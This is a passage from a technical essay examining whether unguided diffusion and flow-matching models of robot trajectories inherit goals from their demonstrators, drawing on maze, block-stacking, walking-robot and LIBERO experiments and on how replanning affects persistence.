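The additional sum measures how much worse each new state was than the demonstrator could have expected. If the dynamics are deterministic, the sum is zero and the earlier result still holds. If they involve chance, the prior still contains the demonstrators' reward but reproduces their caution, whereas guidance with the same reward would favor gambling. This limit matters little for Diffuser as Janner and colleagues present it, because their planning problem has deterministic dynamics.

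Noise causes another complication. The simple sum of two rewards describes finished trajectories, whereas a diffusion model spends most of its time on noisy ones. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what exact guidance requires at a noisy step. Translated into rewards, it is the gradient of

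log E[ exp(R_G(τ)) | noisy array ]

The average runs over all clean trajectories the array could have come from, weighted by their probability under the prior. Uehara and colleagues call this quantity, up to a constant, the soft value function. Exact guidance therefore depends on the prior as well as the reward.

For example, a noisy array might resemble a left turn and a right turn equally, with a reward of 3 for going right and 0 for going left. If 80 per cent of demonstrators went left, the quantity is log(0.8 + 0.2 · e³) = 1.57. If they were evenly split, it is 2.36. If they all went left, it is 0 for every array, so its gradient is zero and guidance has no effect.

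At these steps, partway through denoising, the prior's own output is just as hard to split into one part for physics and another for the demonstrators' reward. Du and colleagues show that the gradient for a noisy product of two distributions is not the sum of the gradients for the two noisy factors. Jackson and colleagues point out that once independent noise is added to every state and action in a trajectory, a noisy action no longer depends only on the noisy state beside it, so the split into physics and policy fails too.

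The neutrality claim still fails, because an exact sampler still samples from p(τ) · h(τ), and the steering at each noisy step depends on the prior more than the simple picture suggests. But the percentages in the table above describe the ideal distribution, and according to Lu and colleagues, earlier guidance methods, including Diffuser's, are not guaranteed to reach it.

### Neutral compared with what?

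One objection to this reply is that it would apply to any policy. Any policy π defines a reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s). If we put this reward into Levine's equations, the value at the last step is V = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. Working backwards, V is 0 at every earlier step too, so the optimal policy is exp(log π − 0), which is π again. Every policy, even that of a robot that twitches at random, is therefore optimal for some reward, if optimality includes the entropy term. If finding a reward in log p(τ) were enough to refute neutrality, no prior could be neutral, and the inheritance claim would be trivially true.

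To fix this, the reward has to come from the demonstrators, as with MEG's utility functions. A reward of log π only restates what the policy does. The hypothesis that the demonstrators wanted to reach the exit is more informative, because it predicts how they would move from rooms where nobody has watched them. Experiments can then test whether a model trained on their trajectories would move in the same way.

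The worry does show that "neutral" means little without a reference distribution. Compared with uniformly random action, one possible reference, the 80 per cent prior favours left, and every prior trained on skilled behaviour is far from neutral. Levine assumes a uniform distribution over actions for simplicity and points out that this loses no generality, since any other distribution can be moved into the reward. The line between prior and reward is therefore partly a matter of convention. Even "uniform" depends on how the actions are defined. If a controller offers three commands that turn left and one that turns right, a uniform choice among them turns left 75 per cent of the time.

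The other common reference is the trained prior itself. Uehara and colleagues call closeness to it "naturalness". The name is sensible for proteins, the subject of many of their examples, but for trajectories "natural" means whatever the demonstrators tended to do. Every prior is neutral by definition when compared with itself, including one trained only on agents who turn left. Calling the prior neutral therefore only reflects a choice of reference, and does not help predict how the model behaves when the guidance is off.

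A more useful reference would be a population whose members move competently in the same environment but don't share a destination. Compared with that population, a prior trained on random journeys through a maze is close to neutral about destinations, while a prior trained on journeys to one corner is biased toward that corner.

### Diffuser as a plain dynamics model

If the prior contributed only physics, it should work as an ordinary dynamics model. Janner and colleagues tried using Diffuser this way inside conventional optimisers such as MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which tries many randomly varied action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and averages them with more weight on those that earn more reward. The combination did no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser works because it couples modelling and planning, not because its predictions are more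 accurate.

This result counts against the idea that all the useful behaviour comes from the reward, but it is weak evidence. The paper reports it in one sentence, without figures. The result may also have occurred because the optimiser was using Diffuser in situations far from its training data, since random action sequences look nothing like the demonstrators' actions. Janner and colleagues themselves warn that powerful optimisers tend to exploit the errors of learned models.

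They also report MPPI's maze scores from a separate test in which the optimiser had the true physics and so made no prediction errors. With a fixed goal, it averaged 16.2, against Diffuser's 119.5. Perfect physics and a reward were not enough for this optimiser to find its way over hundreds of steps. Diffuser had also learned from the recordings what competent journeys through a maze look like. This is a skill, but the destination still came from outside the model. Both results suggest that π adds something important to the prior, but neither shows that this is a goal.

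### Subtracting one model from another

Nuti and colleagues tested for goals more directly. If an expert model's log-probability is a base model's plus a reward, then subtracting the base's from the expert's should leave the reward. They prove that for two error-free diffusion models there is exactly one function, up to an additive constant, that turns the base into the expert when used as guidance. An unguided model trained on goal-directed behaviour can therefore produce the same trajectories as a guided model trained on undirected behaviour. Whether the goal is "in the prior" or "in h" then depends on how somebody built the system.

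For the experiment they used four mazes. In each one they trained a base model on journeys between random starting points and random goals, and eight expert models on journeys to a fixed goal, which made 32 experts in all. For each expert they trained a small network ρ whose gradient had to match the difference between the two diffusion models' outputs:

loss = E ‖ ∇ρ(x_t, t) − (expert output − base output) ‖²

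This network received neither the goal nor any reward, and it needed no access to the maze. After training, Nuti and colleagues mapped the average value of ρ over the maze and checked whether the highest point lay within one grid cell of the expert's true goal. It did in 78 per cent of the 160 maps, which covered five random seeds for each expert. In a small maze, a margin of one cell covers a good share of the floor, so some of those hits could be luck. Chance hits are less likely in the two larger mazes, where the rate was nearly the same, at 77.5 per cent.

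Other checks support this result. New agents trained from scratch on the extracted reward earned about 74 per cent as much as agents trained on the true one, while an agent acting at random earns almost nothing. In a smaller test, cutting each dataset from 10 million transitions to 10,000, or tens of trajectories, only lowered the success rate to 75 per cent. Using the extracted rewards to steer weak models could also improve the behaviour of walking robots.

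The reward r has different signs in these papers' formulas. Levine, like Janner and colleagues, sets the probability that a step is optimal to exp(r), so a higher r is better. Nuti and colleagues use exp(−r) in their background section, which keeps the probability at or below 1 for non-negative rewards but means that a lower r is better. Their learned function ρ has the usual sign and is highest at the goal.

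They also applied the method to two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Safe Stable Diffusion. The safe version has the same trained weights and differs only in its sampling, which steers images away from harmful content. The extracted function still distinguished the two models' outputs with over 90 per cent accuracy. So the method finds a difference in what two systems favour, but it can't identify whether that difference comes from training data, as in the mazes, or from guidance, as it does here.

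The maze result is good evidence that a prior trained on journeys to one place contains information about that place, and that the information has the form of a reward. But this reward is defined only relative to the base model. Anything the two models share cancels in the subtraction, including the physics, the avoidance of walls and any goal common to both sets of demonstrators. If everyone in both datasets had preferred to pass through the middle of the maze, ρ would not reflect that preference. The method therefore can't reveal whether the base model has goals of its own.

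## What unguided models do with data that has one goal, many goals or none

Comparing two diffusion models shows how their preferences differ, but not which preferences they share. To find out what a single model does by itself, researchers have to run it without guidance. They have done this several times, mostly to get a baseline for a guided method, so they usually report how often the model reached the evaluator's goal. A low score could mean either that the model's trajectories were aimless or that they were directed at places that earned no points.

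How much this matters depends on how many goals the demonstrators had. Suppose they pursued k goals equally often, and the unguided model completes one of them in a fraction q of its runs, with no favourite. The evaluator rewards only one of the k, and nothing in the current state indicates which. Then

expected score = q / k

With a single goal, the score is q. With ten goals, a model that always completes one of them scores 10 per cent. In a maze with hundreds of possible destinations, a model that always travels to one of them scores close to zero, and so does a model that moves at random.

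### One goal: stacking blocks

In the block-stacking test, the demonstrator always did roughly the same thing. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations from PDDLStream, a planner that works out symbolically where each block should go and then searches for arm movements to put it there. They then had Diffuser build a tower as tall as possible, sampling from the unmodified prior with only the current state fixed. It scored 58.7 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a perfectly executed stack gets 100.

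They also trained two offline reinforcement learning algorithms on the same recordings, with a reward of 1 for every successful placement. CQL scored 24.4 and BCQ scored 0, so the diffusion model beat both without ever receiving a reward. BCQ did no better than random, which makes this result less impressive. Behaviour cloning would have been a more useful comparison because it also learns without reward. The inheritance claim depends on how far the diffusion model scored above 0. The model built towers with no objective at run time, which an arm moving at random doesn't do.

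The score doesn't show why the model fell short of 100. It may have dropped blocks, or it may sometimes have done something other than stack.

Whether this dataset has one goal also depends on how specifically the goal is described. A second task required the blocks to be stacked in a particular order, and the same trained Diffuser scored 45.6 when guided towards that order. Suppose there are four blocks, and the planner stacked them in all 24 possible orders equally often. An unguided model that built a perfect tower every time would earn full marks on the first task but almost none on the second, because only about 4 per cent of its towers would be in the requested order.

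### One goal, uneven skill: running robots

D4RL's data for walking robots also has one goal, although the agents that produced it were not equally good at reaching it. Three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, have to move forward as fast as they can. For each robot, Fu and colleagues' *medium* dataset contains a million steps from a half-trained policy. *Medium-replay* contains everything recorded during training up to that point, including the first attempts, and *medium-expert* is half expert data and half weaker data. Scores are scaled so that uniformly random actions get 0 and an expert agent gets 100.

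Nuti and colleagues ran Diffuser unguided on these robots as a baseline for their extracted rewards. They used receding-horizon execution with only the current state fixed, in 512 runs for each of five random seeds. The model they had trained on medium-replay data averaged 27.75. Fresh models trained with new seeds averaged 28.38, and a separate model of medium performance averaged 71.44.

The medium-replay scores can be set beside those that Janner and colleagues list for behaviour cloning and for Diffuser with reward guidance on the same data:

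| Robot | Unguided Diffuser (Nuti and colleagues) | Behaviour cloning (Janner and colleagues) | Guided Diffuser (Janner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| Hopper | 24.7 | 18.1 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d | 28.2 | 26.0 | 70.6 |
| Mean | 27.8 | 26.9 | 67.3 |

The columns come from different implementations, so small differences between them mean little. Unguided Diffuser runs about as well as behaviour cloning, as one would expect of a model that copies its demonstrators. The better model's score of 71.44 is also within the range of behaviour cloning, which averages 56.9 on medium data and 71.7 on medium-expert data.

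The difference between 28 and 71 is therefore best read as a difference in skill. The policies behind these recordings all learned from a reward for running forward, but some had learned much more than others. A prior trained on the less skilled policies produces poor attempts at running forward, so its low score is not a sign of neutrality. Everitt and colleagues' capability-adjusted measure is meant to prevent mistaking low ability for the lack of a goal.

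Unusually, guidance in this test adds the same reward that shaped the demonstrators, so R_G and R_D, in the notation of the previous section, point the same way. Guidance therefore makes the model favour the better plans the prior can already produce, rather than redirecting the robot. For Hopper, this raises the score from about 25 to 94. Selecting among unguided plans could exploit the same spread in quality.

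Running forward is fairly weak evidence of goal pursuit. A gait repeats the same cycle, so the reflex table that Orseau and colleagues used as a rival hypothesis might explain much of it. Stacking blocks is harder to explain that way, because where the arm must go next depends on where it put the last block. In both tests, the model does better than chance at the demonstrators' goal, but neither test measures whether it would act differently if the consequences changed.

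### What "undirected" means in a maze

In D4RL's maze data, a planner steers a ball to random destinations. Fu and colleagues nevertheless classify the data as "undirected and multitask". Janner and colleagues also call it undirected, and Nuti and colleagues use the words "undirected" and "exploratory" for journeys between random starting points and random goals. These labels can wrongly suggest that the ball moves aimlessly.

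Fu and colleagues use "undirected" to mean that the data may not be directed towards the specific task that someone now wants done. They included such data to test whether an algorithm can join a recorded journey from A to B with another from B to C and so travel from A to C. Each recorded journey still had a destination. This is clear from the scoring scale, because a score of 100 in these mazes is the performance of the same hand-designed controller that collected the data, when it is given the evaluator's destination.

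A dataset's designers choose how many goals it contains. For a four-legged robot in the same kind of maze, Fu and colleagues recorded one dataset in which the robot always headed for the same goal from a fixed start. In other datasets, it went from random starts to random goals, or to hand-picked locations that did not necessarily include the goal used in the test. The robot's behavior was equally goal-directed in all of these datasets.

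An unguided model has trouble inferring where a recorded journey was heading. The maze controller keeps a record of which waypoints it has already passed, so two journeys can go through the same state on their way to different places. Velocity gives some indication of the destination, but the state doesn't include the destination. A model that receives only the current state can at best reproduce the range of places demonstrators went from there.

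Even a whole journey isn't always enough to tell which dataset it came from. Nuti and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish journeys to one fixed goal from journeys to random goals, using only the reward they had extracted by comparing the two models. It was right 84 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent for guessing, but only 65 per cent of the time for some goals. Errors in the extracted reward could explain part of this. Another likely reason is that some journeys in the "undirected" data go to or past the fixed goal and look just like the expert's.

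### Guidance weight zero

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how an unguided model scores on such data. They trained one network both with and without goals, much as Decision Diffuser is trained with and without returns. Their network generates an action for the current state rather than a whole trajectory. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data.

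The goal labels came from the recordings themselves. For each recorded state and action, Frans and colleagues picked a state that the same trajectory reached later and used it as the goal. The labelled policy therefore learned what demonstrators did when they later got to g, whether or not g was where they were heading. At run time a weight w combines the two estimates as in Decision Diffuser, which with exact sampling produces the policy

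π_w(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · p(g | s, a)^w

where π(a | s) is the demonstrators' average behaviour. The factor p(g | s, a) is the probability that a demonstrator who took action a in state s went on to reach g, with later arrivals counting for less. At w = 0 only the prior is left, and at w = 1 the policy imitates demonstrators who reached g.

A junction with four corridors shows how much the weight w can matter. Suppose demonstrators took each corridor equally often, and 60 per cent of those who went north reached g, compared with 10 per cent for each of the other corridors. The policy then goes north 25 per cent of the time at w = 0, 67 per cent at w = 1 and 99 per cent at w = 3. If the route has five such junctions, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.1 per cent at w = 0, 13 per cent at w = 1 and 93 per cent at w = 3.

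In the tests, Frans and colleagues scored how often the policy reached the evaluator's goal. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a medium maze | 1 | 66 | 77 |
| Ball in a giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Ball in a maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Robot arm moving one cube, from camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
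| Robot arm solving a 3 × 3 puzzle | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the medium maze, the model succeeded 1 per cent of the time without guidance and 66 per cent with it. This is evidence that the prior is not strongly biased toward the evaluator's destination, but it is weaker support for the neutrality claim than it may seem, because the score records only whether the ball reached that one destination. It can't distinguish a model that heads for a random place each time and gets there from one that pushes the ball in random directions, since both would score about 1 per cent.

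The labelled policy was also imitating the same demonstrators. It learned how to get from s to g entirely from their trajectories, and the evaluator only chose g. How well a policy imitated the demonstrators mattered a great deal too. In the medium maze, the flow model reached the goal 66 per cent of the time, while an ordinary goal-conditioned policy with the same data and the same kind of label reached it 9 per cent of the time. The ordinary policy represents its actions with a single bell curve. Where demonstrators went both left and right, a single bell curve tends to cover the actions in between, which lead into the wall.

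Frans and colleagues prove that, for an ideal sampler, adding this kind of goal guidance never makes the policy worse at reaching the goal than the unguided one. The low scores at w = 0 are consistent with that result. Guidance has limits, however, since a weight of 3 scored no higher than a weight of 0 in the puzzle row.

### Robots that never hear the instruction

An unguided model should do much better when the goal is already clear from the surroundings. Experiments on vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction, can test this directly. Without the instruction, the model sees the current scene but has no stated goal.

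In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model without instructions. It generates a short chunk of future actions by flow matching but doesn't predict future states, so it isn't a full trajectory model. It still learns the demonstrators' choices π, and any goals it inherits would have to be in those choices.

The tasks come from *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark for robot arms. In its Spatial suite, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but it must choose the correct one of two identical bowls in different places. Each task in the Object suite has a different object to pick up, and tasks in the Long suite have more steps. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks have the same objects in the same positions and differ only in what the robot has to do with them.

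With instructions, Lian and colleagues' model succeeded in 97.8 per cent of trials on the Spatial suite, 98.8 on Object, 92.0 on Long and 97.4 on Goal. The model without instructions succeeded in 90.2 per cent on Spatial, 99.6 on Object and 86.0 on Long, but 9.8 on Goal.

The three high scores are far above chance. On Spatial, a skilled robot that chose between the two bowls at random would succeed about half the time. This one succeeded nine times out of ten because the arrangement of the objects indicated which bowl the demonstrators would have picked up. Without a reward, stated goal or instruction, it did the demonstrators' task almost as reliably as a model that had been told what to do.

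Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory. The amount that an instruction ℓ can reveal about the action a, once the model has seen the scene v, has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. It also measures how much of the goal has to come from outside the prior. If every scene goes with one task, H(ℓ | v) is zero and the instruction adds no information. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

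Almost every scene in Spatial, Object and Long corresponds to a single task. Lian and colleagues say that every scene does, but *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) checked the benchmark's task files and found that one of Long's nine scenes has two tasks, while the other eight have one each. The ten Goal tasks all share one scene. A model without instructions would have to guess between the two tasks in Long's shared scene, so even if it completed exactly one task in every trial, it would score 90 per cent on Long. The observed 86 per cent is close to that limit.

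### Were the failures completed attempts at other tasks?

On the Goal suite, the model without instructions failed in 90 per cent of trials. Because the evaluator tested all ten tasks equally often, this rate is better evidence than the maze results were of whether the model was flailing or competently doing one of the other nine tasks.

Let n_k be the fraction of trials in which the robot completes task k, whatever the evaluator had in mind. The model doesn't know which task the evaluator wants, and the starting scene is the same for all ten. Its success rate when the evaluator wants task k is then simply n_k, and its average over the suite is

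score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀) / 10

Multiplying the score by ten gives the average number of tasks completed per trial. Unlike the formula q/k, this holds even if the model attempts one task more often than the others. A score of 9.8 per cent means the robot completed an average of 0.98 tasks per trial, so it was far from flailing.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a similar test on three other models. These had learned with instructions, and the researchers removed the instructions only at run time. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the Goal scores:

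| Model, running without instructions | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Implied tasks completed per 100 Goal trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' model | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 98 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| π₀ | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 34 |
| π₀.₅ | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 102 |

Without an instruction, the weakest model, π₀, rarely completed the task even where the scene implied one, perhaps because it had never seen an empty instruction in training. It succeeded in 28 per cent of trials on Spatial and 27 per cent on Object, roughly in line with the implied 34 completed tasks per 100 trials on Goal. The four models thus seem to complete some demonstrated task about as often in the ambiguous scene as in the unambiguous ones, or somewhat more often.

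This is inferred from averages, not counted from what the robots did. A robot may have completed two tasks in some trials and none in others, which would also explain how the number can exceed 100. With 500 trials, chance alone could easily move Lian and colleagues' figure from 98 to 85 or 110. The calculation also doesn't show whether a model varied its choice. A robot that put the bowl on the stove in every trial would score 10 per cent, and so would one that made a new choice each time. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, the first robot would score high for that one outcome and the second would score much lower.

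Fang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, from scenes with one trained task. They recorded where π₀.₅ tried to grasp in 50 trials. With an empty instruction, the grasps still centred on the object that the demonstrators had picked up in that scene. A robot that was competent at grasping but had no preference among objects would have spread its grasps evenly over the objects on the table.

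### When the instruction contradicts the scene

Fang and colleagues also gave the robots instructions for tasks that were possible in a familiar scene but that the demonstrators had not performed there. They counted how often each robot did the new task and how often it did the old one instead:

| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the original training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
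| π₀ | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These models were guided by an instruction but mostly acted as if they had none. *LangForce* and *When Vision Overrides Language* both call this a vision shortcut, a flaw in which the model relies on visual input and neglects the instruction. The inheritance claim predicts the same behaviour, because the robot carries out the demonstrators' task rather than the evaluator's. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) likewise reports that when models fail under changed instructions, they follow familiar behaviours from the demonstrations.

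In another test, Fang and colleagues removed the original target object from the scene but kept the new instructions. The average success rate on the new tasks rose from 20 to 40 per cent. So the robots had been failing some new tasks they were able to do because they went for the old object instead.

A version of classifier-free guidance strengthened the instruction's influence on the actions, using a separately trained image-only model for the estimate without an instruction. With guidance, π₀.₅ completed the instructed task in 21.7 per cent of trials, up from 13.2, and the old task in 36.2 per cent, down from 60.9. This weakened the inherited preference considerably, but the robot still completed the demonstrators' task more often than the instructed one.

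This behaviour may be a memorised motion for each scene rather than goal pursuit, because "go to the bowl" and "go to this spot on the table" predict the same movements in a fixed layout. Lian and colleagues tested an image-only model on 24 simulated household tasks in another benchmark, RoboCasa. It succeeded 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model with instructions. This is some evidence of how far the behaviour extends, though the test scenes and tasks were very similar to those in training.

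Appearance made a much bigger difference. Lian and colleagues trained an image-only model on recordings of real robots. Its training error was 0.13, not far from the 0.08 of the model with instructions. In simulated scenes that looked different, the image-only model almost never succeeded, while the model with instructions succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time. The image-only model needed familiar visual cues to show whatever it had inherited. The result doesn't show whether it lost a goal or an ability, since a robot that can no longer recognise a spoon will fail to move one even if it is still trying to.

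### Counting any task or only the right one

The results of these experiments are consistent once one considers whose goal the score measures. Frans and colleagues' unguided policy almost never reached the goal, while Lian and colleagues' nearly always did in three of the four LIBERO suites. In those three suites, the scene identified the demonstrators' goal, and the evaluator scored that same goal. In the Goal suite and the mazes, the demonstrators had many goals and the evaluator scored one at a time.

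If trajectory diffusion models inherit goals, a model should pursue a goal its demonstrators had, which may not be the goal an evaluator measures. A high score on the evaluator's goal therefore supports the inheritance claim only when the demonstrators shared that goal, as they did in block stacking.

The simulated kitchen in D4RL shows that a scoring rule can completely hide purposeful behaviour. People controlled a robot arm to do things like open the microwave, move the kettle and switch on a light. The test requires a particular final arrangement, such as the microwave and a sliding cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the light on. In the *complete* dataset, the demonstrators did everything the test requires, in order. In *partial*, some recordings solve the whole task and others include unrelated steps. In *mixed*, no recording solves the whole task.

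A model that copied the mixed dataset perfectly would never produce the full final arrangement. Each of its runs might still be a sequence of several steps that a person had meant to do. The model would score high if the evaluator counted any completed step, but zero if only the full arrangement counted.

A similar fix for mazes would be to measure how the ball travels instead of where it ends up. A planner takes a nearly shortest path to wherever it stops, whereas a random walk constantly doubles back. Orseau and colleagues' method does roughly this when it infers a goal from each path separately. It could be applied to an unguided maze model to distinguish purposeful travel to random places from drifting, which the success rates at weight zero cannot do.

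### Data without a goal

The neutrality claim fits best where the demonstrators had no goal. D4RL, for example, includes recordings of running robots controlled by untrained networks. A prior that accurately copied such a network would do about as badly as the network, so it should score near zero. If someone then guided the model towards running forward, that goal would come entirely from the reward.

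An untrained network's weights are random but fixed, so it responds to similar states in similar ways instead of acting uniformly at random. It might bend Hopper's knee every time the robot starts to tip, and an unguided model trained on its trajectories would reproduce the habit. Some utility function would fit this behavior, but it would be a mistake to count it as an inherited goal, because nobody wanted Hopper to bend its knee.

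Some data falls between purposeful and random, with a goal at one level and none at another. D4RL includes recordings from a driving simulator in which a hand-written controller keeps the car in its lane, avoids other cars and turns at random at intersections. Unlike the ball in the maze, the controller has no destination, but it clearly has goals from second to second. An accurate unguided copy would favour no particular destination but would still avoid other cars. An engineer who guided it towards an address would be supplying the destination and relying on the prior for lane keeping and collision avoidance.

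### Giving aimless data a goal

A random walk shows what guidance can achieve when the prior contributes no direction. A walker on a line takes ten steps, each to the left or right with equal probability. Without guidance, it ends up on average where it started. If guidance admits only walks that end ten places to the right, just one of the 1,024 possible walks qualifies, the one that goes right at every step. That plan looks purposeful, although no demonstrator had a purpose. In this case, the premise that h alone determines the outcome is effectively true.

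If the required endpoint is only two places to the right, 210 walks qualify, each with six steps to the right and four to the left. The guided model reaches the endpoint by an indirect route, because most random walks that end there are indirect. With the same guidance, a prior trained on a planner's journeys would tend to produce a direct route, because demonstrators who reached a place had usually gone there on purpose. Guidance sets the destination in both cases, but an efficient route has to come from the prior unless h rewards efficiency separately.

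Aimless data also makes distant goals hard to learn. In a dataset of 1,000 random walks, about one goes ten places to the right in ten steps. Only about one walk in a million goes twenty places to the right in twenty steps. A diffusion model can do better than these figures suggest if it joins short familiar pieces into a long walk, as Diffuser did with its V-shaped paths. The resulting walk is absent from its training data, and whether the model can generate such walks reliably depends on the network as well as on p(τ) · h(τ).

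Researchers who want data without a task often collect it with exploring agents instead of random ones. Frans and colleagues tested reward guidance on ExORL, a collection of such exploratory data. By adjusting the guidance weight, they reached a higher best performance than with two older methods of trading off reward against closeness to the data. This improvement shows how much a supplied objective can raise performance even when the prior has not learned from agents pursuing the evaluator's reward.

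Exploratory data can also reflect a goal, however. An agent that learns to seek out unfamiliar states has novelty as its goal and may pursue it very competently. An unguided model trained on recordings of that agent would head for the places that were new to the agent at the time. It would keep heading for them after they were no longer new, unless the model's input included a record of where it had already been.

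## Whether an unguided model keeps to one goal, recovers and adapts

Completing a demonstrated task is the easiest sign of an inherited goal to test for. Persistence, recovery and adaptation are harder to test for, partly because they depend on how an engineer runs the model as well as on what it has learned. With the same model, an agent can go straight to one destination or switch back and forth between two, depending on how much of each plan it executes before sampling another.

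### Executing one action at a time

Suppose a trajectory prior fits its data perfectly. An agent fixes the current state s, draws one unguided plan, executes the first action and then draws a new plan from wherever that led. The probability that it takes action a is the combined probability of all the plans that begin with a:

P(a | s) = Σ p(τ | s), summed over plans τ that begin with a

With a perfect prior, the unguided agent takes action a in state s with the same frequency as the demonstrators did, which means it follows their behaviour policy. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions from states, and the best such predictor is also the behaviour policy. The two systems therefore act in the same way. The agent discards the rest of each plan and starts the next from fresh noise, so nothing carries over from one plan to the next.

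This explains why the unguided Diffuser that Nuti and colleagues ran on walking robots scored about the same as behaviour cloning. The equivalence is exact only if the agent samples with full noise and gives the model only the current state. Decision Diffuser's low-temperature sampling breaks it, and so does Diffuser's warm start, which keeps part of the previous plan. Imperfect networks can also make different errors. But in the ideal case, this planner can inherit a goal if and only if a cloned policy can.

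### A corridor with two exits

A small example shows what the agent loses by discarding its plans. A corridor has positions from −3 to 3, with an exit at each end. Each demonstrator starts at one of the five interior positions, all equally likely, picks an end at random and walks straight to it. The demonstrators who walk right through position x started at x or further left, which allows x + 3 starting points. Those who walk left through x had 3 − x possible starting points. The behaviour policy therefore steps right with probability

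(x + 3) / ((x + 3) + (3 − x)) = (x + 3) / 6

This is 1/2 in the middle, 2/3 at position 1 and 5/6 at position 2. Let E_x be the average number of steps that a clone needs from position x. By symmetry,

E₀ = 1 + E₁
E₁ = 1 + (2/3)E₂ + (1/3)E₀
E₂ = 1 + (1/6)E₁

The solution is E₁ = 3.6 and E₀ = 4.6, whereas a demonstrator needs 3 steps from the middle. The same method gives the probability that the clone leaves by the opposite end from the one it first stepped towards, which is 3/16. For comparison:

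| Walker starting at 0 | Average steps | Leaves by the end opposite its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3 | 0% |
| Prior, executing each plan to its end | 3 | 0% |
| Prior, executing two actions per plan | 3.8 | 8% |
| Prior, executing one action per plan | 4.6 | 19% |
| Random walk | 9 | 33% |

Every plan in the three middle rows goes straight to one end. The noise at the start of sampling determines which end, so an agent that discards the plan also discards the goal. The clone doesn't keep to any one of the demonstrators' goals, but it still reaches an exit about twice as fast as a random walker, and each step it takes is one that some demonstrator took from the same position.

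The wandering disappears if the state includes the direction of the last step. No demonstrator turned round, so everyone who had just stepped right stepped right again. A clone with this information picks a direction once, at random, and keeps to it.

Keeping to a goal doesn't guarantee returning to it, however. Suppose the walker has gone from 0 to 1 on its way to the right-hand exit when something pushes it back to −1. A demonstrator who wanted that exit would simply walk right again. The model's chance of leaving by the right depends on how it runs:

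| How the model runs | Leaves by the right |
|---|---|
| New plan at every step, from position alone | 19% |
| New plan straight after the push, executed to its end | 33% |
| Old plan finished first, then a new one executed to its end | 67% |
| One action at a time, with its own last action in the state | 100% |
| One action at a time, with velocity in the state, if the push leaves it moving left | 0% |

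The last two versions are equally persistent when nothing disturbs them. A push changes the velocity but not the record of the model's last action, so the version that relies on velocity switches to the opposite goal and pursues it just as steadily.

### Commitment in robots

Robots trained on human demonstrations face the same problem when people did a task in more than one way. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion to generate short sequences of robot actions from recent observations. The model doesn't generate future states, so it is a form of behaviour cloning rather than a full trajectory model. It receives no reward, goal or instruction.

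In the Push-T test, a robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and from a certain position it can go round the block on either side. Diffusion Policy went left and right about equally often and stuck to one side within each run. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third, BET, failed to commit to either. Another test used a simulated kitchen, where people had recorded 566 demonstrations, each with four tasks in arbitrary order. Diffusion Policy handled at least four objects in 96 or 99 per cent of runs, depending on the type of network, compared with 44 per cent for BET. The scoring counted any of the tasks in any order and didn't require a particular goal, so this is good evidence that an unguided model can finish one task and go on to the next.

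The type of network mattered much more in another test, where a scripted demonstrator pushed two blocks into two squares in random order. The transformer version of Diffusion Policy placed both blocks 94 per cent of the time, while the convolutional version did so only 11 per cent of the time.

Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions before replanning worked best on most tasks. Successive plans can be inconsistent if the robot executes fewer actions, and it reacts too slowly if it executes more. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in a row of eleven positions, where the demonstrator walked forward but paused for several steps in the middle. A model given only the current position has no information about how long it has been waiting. When every move worked as intended, executing ten actions at a time reproduced the demonstrator's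 pauses exactly, but when moves failed 40 per cent of the time, executing one action at a time worked best.

They found the same pattern on Push-T with VQ-BeT, a transformer policy that generates short sequences of actions, known as chunks. They added noise to the actions that the robot executed and measured the success rate, in per cent:

| Execution | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
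| Each chunk without replanning | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| One action per chunk | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| One action per chunk, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Bidirectional Decoding samples a batch of action chunks at each step and selects for agreement with the previous plan. It also selects for chunks that resemble the output of a well-trained copy of the model and differ from that of a half-trained copy. Across seven simulated tasks, it improved Diffusion Policy's results by a relative 32 per cent. The method does not specify a task, so an engineer can use it to make a model more persistent without specifying a goal.

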